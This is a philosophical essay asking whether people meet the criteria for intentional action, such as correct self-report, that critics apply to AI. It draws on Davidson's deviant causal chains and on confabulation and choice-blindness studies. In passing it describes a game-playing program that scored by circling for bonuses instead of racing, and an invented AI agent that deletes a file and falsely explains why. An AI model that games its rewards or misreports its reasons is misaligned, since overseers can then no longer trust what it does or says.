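# Do Humans Pass the Tests of Intentional Action Applied to AI?

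## What does it mean for an action to be caused in the right way?

Philosophers of action study what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of a person raising her arm if we take away the fact that the arm went up. The most widely held answer since the 1960s is the causal theory of action, according to which behavior is intentional action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Critics who deny that AI systems act can say that nothing in the systems causes their behavior in the right way. Defenders of the parity argument reply that people also fail strict versions of this test, and still act. Judging either side requires knowing what the right way is, and philosophers have not agreed on that.

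### Having a reason and acting on it

The modern theory comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose papers on the subject from 1963 onward are collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He starts from everyday explanations, such as that someone flipped a switch because she wanted to turn on the light. Her reason combines a "pro attitude", meaning a desire, a sense of duty or anything else that favors actions of some kind, with a belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson calls the pair the primary reason. In his example, the flip also alerts a prowler she doesn't know is there. Flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the prowler are one event under three descriptions. The event is intentional under the first two, which her reason explains, but not under the third.

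So far the reason only has to fit the action, but more than one reason can fit the same action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get both there. Either desire, together with the matching belief, makes sense of the trip. Suppose he in fact went for the haircut. According to Davidson, this is true because the wish for a haircut caused the trip and the wish for soda did not. Some philosophers who reject the causal theory appeal instead to what would have happened in other circumstances: Larry would have gone without the soda, but not without the haircut. They think such facts depend on his purposes and not on causes.

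Davidson argued against followers of Wittgenstein, among them A. I. Melden, who held that a reason is logically tied to the action it explains and so cannot be its cause. Davidson replied that the logical tie is between the descriptions of the reason and the action. A burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun's rays and the burn are separate things. Davidson also denied that a causal claim needs a known law behind it. Someone who watches a rock go through a window knows what broke it without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows.

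In the same 1963 paper, Davidson concedes that an agent can be wrong about her own reasons. He was thinking only of people, but the point bears directly on AI. Suppose a man poisons Charles, and wants both to spare Charles pain and to have him out of the way. He may sincerely say he did it to spare Charles pain when he actually did it to have him out of the way.

### The climber and the wild pigs

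Fit and causation together are still not enough to make an action intentional. Davidson gave the best-known counterexample in a 1973 paper. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he believes that loosening his hold would rid him of both, so he has a primary reason to let go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the rope slips. His reason both favored and caused the loosening of his grip, but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally.

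Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. An obvious repair is to add another mental step between the reason and the movement, such as a specific desire to loosen the climber's hold. Davidson saw that the same problem then arises at each step, because nervousness could be how the first desire causes the second, or how the second causes the loosening. Requiring an intention doesn't solve the problem either. Sara Bernstein's *Deviant Causation and the Law* describes a mountaineer who intends to drop his companion and is unnerved simply by forming that intention. The problem is in how the mental state causes the movement, regardless of which mental state it is.

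In Davidson's other example, which he credits to Daniel Bennett, the causal chain goes wrong at a later point. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman wanted this death and caused it, but few people would say that he killed his victim intentionally.

Philosophers usually call the two cases basic and nonbasic deviance. In basic deviance, the causal chain deviates between the mental state and the bodily movement, and there is no action. In nonbasic deviance, it deviates between the movement and the outcome, so the agent still acts intentionally under a narrower description. The gunman, for example, did intentionally pull the trigger. Nonbasic deviance can also occur entirely inside the agent's body. Geert Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, borrows a case from Ralf Stoecker in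 which a clumsy man injects himself with a useless drug against nausea, hurts himself so badly with the needle that he vomits, and then feels better. This case is nonbasic, like the one with the pigs, because he gave himself the injection on purpose.

For the question whether something acts at all, basic deviance is the one to watch. The gunman is an agent whatever the pigs do.

### Candidates for the right way

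A right-way condition is a proposed requirement on how a reason must cause behavior for the behavior to be intentional. Some of the proposals below are production conditions, which concern how the behavior came about, regardless of what the agent later says about it. Another is a report condition, which concerns whether the agent can correctly say why it behaved as it did. The report condition doesn't restrict how a reason causes behavior, but it is included because people treat it as a test of intentional action.

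| Condition | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a plan | The outcome comes about by roughly the route the agent planned. | Production |
| Immediacy | The intention causes the movement with nothing in between. | Production |
| Sensitivity to reasons | With different reasons, the behavior would have differed to suit. | Production |
| Continuing guidance | The intention steers the movement until it ends. | Production |
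| Reliability | The route is one that regularly turns the agent's intentions into matching results. | Production |
| Conscious initiation | A conscious intention starts the movement. | Production |
| Correct self-report | The agent can say correctly why it behaved as it did. | Report |

Requiring that events match the agent's plan rules out the case of the pigs, because the gunman's plan didn't include a stampede. This requirement helps less with the climber, who had no plan for how his fingers would open. Requiring that a movement follow its mental cause immediately rules out the climber's attack of nerves, but Keil objects that it also rules out many ordinary intentional movements, which follow their mental causes after a gap.

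Sensitivity and guidance come closer to explaining what went wrong on the mountain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the climber's hands would have opened in just the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had realized that a safety latch still fastened it to him. A man who was letting go on purpose would have adjusted. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, adopts a weak standard of sensitivity from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and applies it to people and machines alike. The agent needs an internal mechanism that, in at least some alternative scenario, would recognize a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. The climber is presumably reasonable on most days, but the process that opened his hand fails this test, since hardly any reason would have held off an attack of nerves. Whether a particular action passes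 therefore depends on the process that produced it, even if the agent generally responds to reasons.

Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, prefers reliability as the condition for an action to be caused in the right way. A brain–computer interface turns a user's brain activity into commands for a computer. Yashin imagines one that is almost as reliable as the body and that the user has practiced with enough to simply act through it. He argues that whether a malfunction makes a causal chain deviant depends on where one draws the boundary of the system that enables the action. If that is right, an action does not have to involve muscles to be caused in the right way.

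Conscious initiation does not help with the climber, whose wish may have been fully conscious. It is on the list because of experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, which some readers took to show that conscious intentions do not cause movements.

The requirement of correct self-report has its philosophical roots in Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 work. She held that an action is intentional under a description only if the person knows that the description applies to it. If a man is asked why he is pumping water and honestly answers that he wasn't aware he was, then he wasn't pumping water intentionally. This knowledge concerns *what* one is doing as much as *why*, so Anscombe's condition is related to the report condition but not quite the same. Anscombe also thought this knowledge was part of what makes a movement the action it is, and her followers would resist treating it as commentary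 after the fact.

Davidson answered with the case of a man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies. The man has no confidence that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is certainly doing it intentionally. Anscombe's defenders reply that if he had only one try, his success would owe too much to luck to count as intentional, and that if he can check and press again, he does know what he is doing. This reply works less well against John Schwenkler's case of a man filling a cistern. The man knows that several of the cisterns around him are broken, but not which ones. His own is sound, he is in full control, and luck plays no part in how he fills it, but he can say only that he thinks he is filling it.

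On the causal theory, then, the man who poisoned Charles may misstate his motive and still have acted on one, so a false report is not by itself a sign that the action was caused in the wrong way.

### Davidson's doubt, and Keil's defense of it

Davidson did not expect anyone to complete the list of conditions. He wrote that the way in which attitudes must cause an action was something "I despair of spelling out". He argued that if someone stated conditions exact enough to rule out every deviant case, the word "cause" would be unnecessary, because one could say that whenever these conditions hold, an intentional action of a certain type occurs. That would be a strict law connecting states of mind with behavior. Davidson argued in other papers that there are no such laws, partly because ascribing beliefs and desires to people involves a standard of rationality that has no counterpart in physics.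 If he is right, no one can fully state the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

Keil calls this position "defeatism" and thinks it is correct. In 1970, Alvin Goldman proposed leaving the details to neurophysiology instead. Keil answers that nothing in physiology alone separates right causal routes from wrong ones, just as a drug's main effect differs from its side effects only in being the one people want. Someone must sort the cases in terms of intentions before a physiologist can look for what the bad ones share. Keil also objects to defining action in terms of "guidance" or "control". Both words already describe an agent doing something, so the definition assumes part of what it is meant to explain.

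Keil's deeper objection to plans is that hardly anything happens exactly as planned, and most of the departures do not matter. Plans are incomplete, much as *Madame Bovary* leaves it open whether Emma has a mole on her right shoulder. The gunman's plan did not rule out the pigs, because he had never thought about pigs. Keil therefore proposes that a deviant chain is one that departs from the intention as the agent would spell it out *afterwards*, once he knows what happened. Keil ties this later verdict to the agent's state beforehand, which fixed what he would have answered had someone warned him, so the agent is not free to change his mind. The test, which Keil borrows from Christoph Lumer, is whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way had he known of the complication. A soccer player whose shot brushes the goalkeeper's hands on its way in would have kicked it just the same,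 so he scored intentionally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution to the problem of deviance, so Davidson's doubt has stood up well. But he despaired only of a complete definition, one that leaves no talk of agency unexplained. People could tell that the climber did not let go on purpose before anyone had a formula, and insensitivity to reasons explains much of why. Alfred Mele has suggested that the climber's motor control misfires in a way science could identify, and Keil allows that basic deviance may therefore turn out to have a physiological mark. Keil thinks nonbasic deviance is beyond such treatment, whereas many others, including Davidson, consider basic deviance the harder kind. Either way, there is no complete standard to appeal to, so a critic who says that a machine's behavior isn't action because it has the wrong sort of cause needs to name the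 condition it fails.

### How a language model produces its words

The machines discussed here are mostly language models, programs that continue a text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes the steps. The program reads the text so far as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Those tokens determine the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token. A selection rule then picks one, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. The rule may always pick the top-scoring token, or it may draw one at random with the odds weighted by the scores, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens.

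A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to answer only that it is done, then asks for the number a few turns later. Shkolnikov notes that if the temperature is zero until that last question and above zero for the answer, repeated runs can give different numbers, even though the model's state was identical in all of them up to that point. So no run had settled on its own number before the question. The question also adds tokens, which changes the state, so a later answer about an earlier choice comes from a different state than the choice did.

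The internal state consists of activations, large arrays of numbers that the network computes at each step. Researchers can train small programs called probes to read information from the activations. They can also edit the activations and see whether the output changes.

Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. This text can affect what follows because it joins the tokens that the model works from. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a direct test of this, with models that had to find their way through small grid worlds described in text. When the researchers transplanted the opening of the reasoning from one decision into another and then forced a choice, the action followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing the activations during the reasoning gave them only limited control. The written reasoning therefore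 helped cause the action, at least in that setting. Outsiders cannot always read this reasoning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, returns it to programmers in encrypted form, and with Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, programmers get no readable reasoning text unless they ask for a summary.

A model may not have written the words attributed to it in a conversation. A programmer who sends a conversation to Claude supplies all the earlier turns, including Claude's, and can also write the start of Claude's next reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response* recommended this as a way to steer the format of an answer. One of the company's examples asks for Claude's favorite color and begins the reply for it, naming green and stopping at "because". The model then supplies reasons for a preference that somebody else typed. Newer models restrict the practice, and according to Anthropic's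 *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), an attempt on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. Anyone who runs a model with public parameters on their own computer can still write whatever they like into its reply.

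## How does the parity argument run?

When a critic names a condition for intentional action that AI behavior fails, a defender of the parity argument can reply that people fail it too and still act intentionally. Two invented cases help us judge what this reply achieves.

A clerk and an AI agent, working in different offices, each have the job of tidying a shared folder. The agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open, move and delete files. When a warning appears that storage is nearly full, each deletes an old customer file. A manager asks why, and each answers that the file was a duplicate. A second copy did exist, but it made no difference. The clerk wanted the warning off her screen and would have deleted the file anyway, although she sincerely believes her answer. Engineers rerun the agent's task without the second copy, and the agent still deletes the file. It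 leaves the file alone when they remove the warning instead.

### The argument in steps

Suppose a critic says that the agent did not delete the file intentionally, because it cannot correctly say why it deleted it. This test is the report condition, but any other candidate for the right way could replace it, so call the test T.

1. Behavior is intentional action only if it passes T.
2. The behavior of AI systems fails T.
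3. The behavior of people often fails T.
4. People nevertheless act intentionally in those cases.
5. So passing T is not required for intentional action.

The critic relies on the first two lines, which imply that AI systems do not act. One can reply by granting that AI systems fail T but disputing that action requires passing T. The clerk misstated her reason, so she fails T. Yet she chose the file, pressed the key, and would have stopped if a colleague had told her that the customer's case was still open. Few people would deny that she deleted the file on purpose.

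Logically, one clear case like hers is enough to refute T, since T is supposed to hold for every action. The word "often" matters because a critic can deny that a single awkward case was an action without changing much about what counts as one. If such failures are common in ordinary life, the critic has to deny that much of what people ordinarily do is action.

The failure and the action must also occur in the same piece of behavior. Suppose a clerk deletes one file on purpose and explains it correctly, then knocks the delete key with her elbow and invents an explanation for that. She acts intentionally in the first case and fails T only in the second, so she is not a counterexample.

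Even when the parity argument succeeds, it leaves open whether the AI agent acted. Suppose someone argues that a stranger cannot be a doctor because he isn't wearing a white coat. Pointing out that many doctors don't wear one refutes this argument, but it doesn't show that the stranger is a doctor. Similarly, the AI agent might fail some other condition for action, or have nothing that counts as a belief or desire to act on.

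Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, accept the same limit in a wider debate about whether language models have minds. They answer two common arguments against attributing minds to these models and conclude only that neither is decisive. They argue separately that when something converses coherently and seems to know things, the reasonable default is to credit it with a mind unless there is special reason not to. They defend only undemanding states such as beliefs and desires, and urge more caution about conscious experience. Someone who wants to show that the agent acted, and not just that one objection fails, needs some positive ground of this kind.

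### What a defender of the test can say

A critic who wants to keep T, or something like it, has three options.

One response is to weaken the test until the clerk passes. The critic might require only that the agent *usually*, rather than always, explains itself correctly, or might drop reports and require that the behavior would have changed to suit different reasons. The clerk passes this last test, because she would have spared the file if the case had been open. The engineers can find out whether the AI agent passes by rerunning the task with a note in the folder saying that the case is open. Weakening the test is a respectable response, but it gives up the original objection, and the AI agent may pass the new version too.

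The critic can also keep T and accept that people act intentionally less often than we think. On this view, the clerk didn't delete the file intentionally either. This is acceptable for a few odd cases, since people do plenty of things absentmindedly. But if people often misreport their reasons, the clerk's employer could rarely hold her responsible for anything she did. Jerry Fodor, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote, described the extreme version of this problem. He wrote that if his wanting something is not what causes him to reach for it, then nearly everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world".

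The remaining option is to find a relevant difference between the clerk and the agent. Both gave a false reason, but the clerk may have something else that makes her behavior an action and that the agent lacks. For example, she might treat "it was a duplicate" as a rule that now binds her, and keep the next file that has no copy. The difference has to be real, and it has to matter to whether something is an action, which a physical difference such as having fingers does not obviously do.

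A critic who takes this course no longer claims that every action must pass T, but may still treat passing T as evidence of action. We have many reasons to think that the clerk acts, so one false explanation hardly weakens the case. With an unfamiliar machine, we may have little evidence except what it writes about itself, so a false explanation removes much of the case that it acts. The numbered argument does not apply to this position, because it is only an argument against T as a requirement.

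Grzankowski and colleagues pose a similar choice to people who say a language model has no beliefs because it is "just" multiplying matrices. Human behavior can also be described in terms of cells and chemistry, and most people don't think this description rules out beliefs. So the skeptic must either accept that the same reasoning rules out human minds or explain why a physical description rules out beliefs in the machine but not in the person. These are the second and third options again, applied to belief instead of action.

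### Buckner and the inflated human

The idea that critics hold machines to a standard people do not meet has a precedent in research on animals. Buckner, a philosopher, coined the word "anthropofabulation" in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* for the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human performance. Buckner's main example was the dispute over whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", meaning a grasp of what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees had some success at responding to what rivals could see, but largely failed when the task called for cooperation. Skeptics led by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli replied that a genuine theory of mind must work across very different situations. But Povinelli also conceded that people seldom use this general ability in everyday dealings with one another.

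Buckner thinks the skeptics tie a vague term to human-level ability and then exaggerate what that ability is. His remedy comes from David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that a hypothesis about a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. Buckner draws on this to propose that researchers choose criteria they can fairly apply to both sides, be as skeptical about people as about animals, and set the bar at what children and ordinary adults typically do. A comparison breaks these rules if, for instance, a young child takes a test in a parent's lap and a chimpanzee takes it with strangers behind Plexiglas.

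Buckner does not forbid a criterion that people typically meet and animals fail, so his principle is more lenient toward T than the numbered argument is. If the clerk's mistake were a rare lapse, T could still describe typical human performance and so satisfy his rules, but it could not be a requirement on every action.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, applies the diagnosis to deep neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many numerical links between simple units. Critics had said that the networks need too much data, that doctored images fool them, that nobody can see how they reach their decisions, and that they exploit flaws in the scoring instead of solving the task. Buckner judges people by the same standards. For example, a network may train on millions of labeled images, whereas an infant seems to learn what a toy is from a single encounter.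 Buckner thinks a fair count of that encounter might run to tens of thousands of examples, because ten minutes with a toy offers many different views of it, and the brain replays them during sleep.

His answer on exploiting flaws compares a program with human players. A program learning a boat-racing game never finished the race because it scored more by turning in circles and collecting bonus items. Human players of *Fallout 4* found that building and scrapping statues earned them a little experience each time, and some kept at it for twelve hours straight. We blame the game for this, and nobody concludes that those players lacked real intelligence.

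Buckner's discussion of the charge that networks are black boxes resembles the example of the clerk and the file. He distinguishes what led to a decision from what would justify it. People commonly confuse the two, assuming that when they justify a choice they are also reporting its causes. He cites research on split-brain patients and choice blindness as evidence that this is often false. He also describes an experiment in which researchers collected explanations from people playing the video game *Frogger* and trained a system to attach them to the moves of a program playing the same game. People found these explanations more satisfying than more accurate ones, such as the program's own confidence values, but the researchers conceded that the explanations had no direct causal link to what had produced the moves. A manager may likewise prefer "it was a duplicate" to a page of numbers, but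 that preference is not evidence of why the file was removed.

Buckner isn't trying to prove that neural networks are intelligent, and he allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of them than of people. He leaves language out of the 2021 paper, although he thinks the same biases appear there.

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A nervous student can fail a test on material she knows. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) observe that researchers readily say a language model may answer well without being competent, but seldom say it may be competent and still answer badly. In one study of sentences with clauses nested inside one another, people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects. The people had received instructions, training and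 feedback, and the models had received none of these. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

Evenhandedness can justify either leniency or strictness toward both humans and models, though. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies Buckner's term to researchers who expect near-perfect grammar from a model while overlooking human slips. If a slip can hide real ability in a model as it does in a person, both deserve some leniency. But if human slips reveal more about human ability than linguists have assumed, they should count against people too. Anyone who applies T fairly to the clerk and the agent faces the same choice.

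### Zerilli and colleagues on transparency

A second source of the parity argument is a debate about regulation. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords wrote that no one should use an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reply that human officials do not meet this standard. A loan officer's decision may depend heavily on the first few seconds of a meeting and on how much he likes the applicant. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search for precedents to support it. Even a judge who lists how much weight she gave each factor cannot say how her brain arrived at those weights.

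Zerilli and colleagues propose asking machines for the kind of explanation that people give each other. For example, Mary's friends might hear that she stayed home on Saturday because she had an expensive week and is saving for a house. This explanation is useful to them although it leaves out her neurons, and an account of every neuron would be useless. Similarly, a driver might learn from an insurance program that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than a tenth of her driving had been at night. They add that the strictness of the standard should depend on the stakes of the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

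They consider the reply that human decisions are safer because committees make many of them, and members have to justify themselves to each other. They answer that having to give reasons does not ensure that the reasons are good, and cite a well-known 1978 experiment in which people asked others to let them cut into the line for a photocopier. Those who added "because I have to make copies" had more success than those who gave no reason, although the addition explained nothing.

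Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people ask more of machines than of humans because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This is close to Buckner's diagnosis, since both attribute the stricter standard to an inflated view of human beings.

The argument has critics. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but thinks their hidden processes are more stable and less dangerous than those of AI. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards for algorithms in some situations. Zerilli and colleagues themselves would probably accept a stricter rule for machines if machines could become far more accurate and fair than people.

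That concession shows how a rule differs from a condition for counting as an action. A regulator can sensibly demand something no official has ever achieved, just as a city can demand cleaner buses than any now on its roads. But if philosophers say that nothing is an action unless it passes T, and the clerk acts without passing it, their claim is false. Human failings therefore count for more against a claim about what action is than against a rule.

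### From competence and transparency to deviance

Buckner writes about competence, and Zerilli and colleagues write about transparency. Neither work is about deviant causal chains, and the three subjects are distinct. Davidson's climber, whose nerves loosened his grip on the rope, was able to let go on purpose. With the right instruments, a physiologist might have traced every step from his thought to his fingers. The climber would then be both competent and transparent, but his behavior would still not be intentional. By contrast, the clerk deleted the file on purpose, even though neither she nor her manager knows why.

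If T is the report condition, the argument needs little added to it. The defender of parity has to show that people misreport their reasons even when they clearly act, and the evidence in Buckner and in Zerilli and colleagues is at least of the right kind.

Using the parity argument against a production condition requires much more evidence, because the clerk, like the man who poisoned Charles, may have misstated her motive but still acted on a motive in the ordinary way. To use the argument against the condition that action must be sensitive to reasons, someone would have to find human behavior that was intentional but not sensitive to reasons.

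Such cases may be hard to find. Suppose the file records an embarrassing error the clerk made. She wants the file gone, and the thought of deleting it unnerves her so much that her hand jerks onto the key. Her behavior fails the sensitivity test, but now nobody would say that she deleted the file on purpose. Line 4 of the argument is false of her, and T gives the right result. In general, the more a human case resembles the climber's, the less it supports the parity argument.

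The argument can still be used against production conditions. Keil's objection to immediacy, that many intentional movements follow their mental causes only after a gap, has the same form. That objection works because of evidence about how movements come about, and it doesn't rely on anyone's account of their own reasons.

The human failure must also be the same as the machine's. Shkolnikov describes two ways of misreading a language model that show how easily the two failures can differ. The first, as in the case of the secret number, is to take a later report as evidence of what was already there when the model chose. Here the clerk's false report is a fair parallel to the agent's. The second is to read a preference into a randomly drawn output when the model's scores favored another. Suppose the agent's scores strongly favored keeping the file, but the draw landed on the command to delete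 it. The problem is then how the deletion came about, and a clerk who only misdescribes her motive is not a parallel case. Her case therefore cannot excuse the agent from a production condition that it fails for this reason.

### Consistency and "you do it too"

The parity argument can sound like the fallacy known as *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". When a doctor warns that smoking causes cancer, a patient might reply that the doctor smokes too, but that has no bearing on whether the warning is true. Similarly, if a manager complains that the AI agent deleted a file and gave a false reason, it is no defense that clerks do the same, because that doesn't make the reason true or bring back the file.

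The numbered argument is different because the critic has made a claim about all action, which includes the clerk's deletion of the file. Her failure to pass T is therefore evidence against the critic's claim, just as a black swan is evidence against the claim that all swans are white. The doctor's smoking is not evidence against the claim about cancer, because that claim does not imply that doctors don't smoke.

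Consistency requires the critic to apply T to both the clerk and the agent, but a critic who does so can consistently conclude that neither acted. To reject T instead, we must be more confident that the clerk acted than that action requires T. Most people seem to have that confidence when T is the report condition, since they would still say that she deleted the file on purpose after learning that she had misstated her motive. With other conditions, we might keep T and conclude that she did not act, as we did when her hand jerked.

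Someone commits the fallacy again if they go beyond the fifth line and conclude that the AI agent acted, or that its false explanation doesn't matter. The manager may still insist on accurate explanations from anyone or anything with permission to delete files, because she needs to know which file will be deleted next.

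## What do confabulation and choice blindness show about people?

The clerk who misstated why she deleted a file was invented, and the parity argument must rest on real cases. Most of the evidence concerns confabulation, which means giving a sincere but ungrounded explanation of one's own behavior. Psychologists usually study it by secretly manipulating the situation, so that they know something about a participant's choice that she doesn't.

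A change that experimenters make can help cause a person's choice only if they make it before she chooses. A later change can still influence what she says about that choice and what she chooses next.

### The stockings on the right

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a supposed consumer survey in which they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad.

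The researchers found this effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. In another survey, 378 people chose among four different nightgowns and also favored the right-hand end. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why, but suggested that shoppers hold off on what they see first because they like to look at everything before deciding. Whatever the reason, the stockings were arranged before anyone chose, so their order could influence the choice itself.

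In a study of word association, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorizing the pairs doubled the frequency of the answers the researchers were aiming for, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

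Some people even got cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and half saw him act cold and rigid. His looks and accent were the same in both versions, but most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students denied that disliking the man had influenced how they rated his accent, and said his accent had made them dislike him.

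Participants also reported being influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. In one study, students read a passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how much the passage moved students, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving.

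Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe what causes their judgments, but look for a plausible cause and report that. In support, they point out that people who only read about the experiments predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. On this view, an explanation is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. A person who is right in this way still meets the report condition, though she would fail a stricter version that required her to know her reason by looking inward.

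### What the shoppers could have known

Nisbett and Wilson list several weaknesses in their own studies. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. The studies tested only answers that people gave seconds or minutes later, without coaching, so they don't show that people could never report such influences. The researchers had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. This biased the results less than it might have, because the researchers' own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

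A more serious problem is that the evidence concerns groups. The ratio of almost four to one shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but some of those who took the rightmost pair would have taken it anyway, and nobody can say which ones. In the word study, if 10 percent of students gave the expected answer without a cue and 20 percent gave it with one, then about half of those who gave it with the cue probably didn't need the cue. A student who explained his answer by saying that his mother used Tide may well have been right.

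When the experimenters asked directly, about a third of the students said that the word pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real awareness, because the number of students who reported an influence differed so much from the estimated number influenced. For one word, nobody reported an influence, and for another, the number who did was 244 percent of the estimate.

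Early critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and criticized the statistics in some of the studies. A reanalysis of a later experiment that Nisbett ran with a colleague found clear evidence that its participants had access to what had influenced them.

The dispute over what the shoppers could have known continues. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stockings, argues that researchers have confused the process of making a decision with the causes of that process. Introspection, if it works, gives us knowledge of the process. A shopper might know that she felt each pair in turn and that the last seemed softest. But to learn that the order had made it seem so, she would need to compare many shoppers, as the interviewers did.

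This is a good defense of introspection, and it also shows that "why did you choose that pair?" has more than one true answer. The shopper wanted the best pair and took the one that seemed best to her. If she says so, she has stated her reason correctly, although she has missed something that helped to produce it. But when she denied that position mattered, she made a claim about causes and was probably wrong.

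The stockings were also an unusually favorable case for the experimenters. Because the pairs were identical, the choice was arbitrary, meaning that the shoppers had no reason to rank one pair above another. But they didn't know the pairs were identical, and the question implied that one was better, so they had to find something to say about it.

### When one hemisphere explains what the other did

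Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere. A picture flashed to the left of where someone is looking goes to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. Researchers can therefore show a picture to a patient's right hemisphere, watch what the left hand does, and then ask a question that only the left hemisphere can answer aloud.

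Michael Gazzaniga describes the best-known test of this kind in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a snowstorm to a patient's right hemisphere and a bird's foot to the left. The patient picked matching pictures, a shovel with his left hand and a chicken with his right. The researchers asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. His speaking left hemisphere had no information about the snow, so the honest answer would have been that he didn't know. Instead he began, as *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes him, "Oh, that's simple," and said that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

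*A little history goes a long way* recounts tests of P.S., a patient who could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. When researchers flashed the words "stand up" to his right hemisphere, he stood. An experimenter asked him why, and he answered, "Oh, I needed to stretch." The command had caused him to stand, but his explanation came from the left hemisphere, which had never received the command.

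Gazzaniga believes that everyone's left hemisphere has an "interpreter" that constantly looks for explanations of events. That is a broad claim to base on a handful of patients. Gazzaniga himself writes that his first three cases were unusual, because most people's right hemispheres cannot manage even rudimentary language. P.S. was hardly typical, since his right hemisphere could read commands.

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, add that surgeons cut different connections in different patients, and that the hemispheres can still exchange some information. It may travel through deeper parts of the brain that the surgery spares. One hemisphere may also pick up cues from small movements of the eyes or face that the other sets off. In the early experiments, patients often said that they had seen nothing on the left. But every patient whom researchers have tested for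 it can detect and locate a flash anywhere in view, and can even do so in words. De Haan and colleagues therefore suggest that "nothing" may have meant that the patient saw something and couldn't name it. They don't apply this to the chicken shed, but it makes one less certain how little a speaking patient knew when he answered.

An episode from Gazzaniga's laboratory shows how easily researchers can misread these patients. He and a colleague flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. They concluded that the brain had combined the two words. Then they tried "sky" and "scraper", and the patient drew a sky above a comblike scraper. Each hemisphere had drawn its own word, one after the other, on the same sheet.

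The experimenters' question, "Why did you do that?", implies that the person did it and can say why. Nobody has told the patient that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, so when he finds his own hand on a picture of a shovel, he may offer his best guess. A transcript won't always show whether he thought he was guessing or remembering.

Even if we take the patients' stories at face value, a critic of the parity argument can reply that surgery had disconnected these patients' speaking hemisphere from the one that acted. The argument requires evidence of similar failures in people with intact brains.

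### Swapping the photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to study choice blindness. The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the pictures face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, in some rounds, explained the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each picture and slid across the face the participant had turned down.

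The swap therefore came *after* the choice. The faces were out of sight for about two seconds.

Most people explained why they preferred the face in their hand. The researchers used the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another. They analyzed 354 swaps among 118 people, after dropping two participants who had seen through a badly performed trick. Participants caught 46 of the swaps (13 percent) at the time, counting any sign that they noticed something wrong, not only open accusations.

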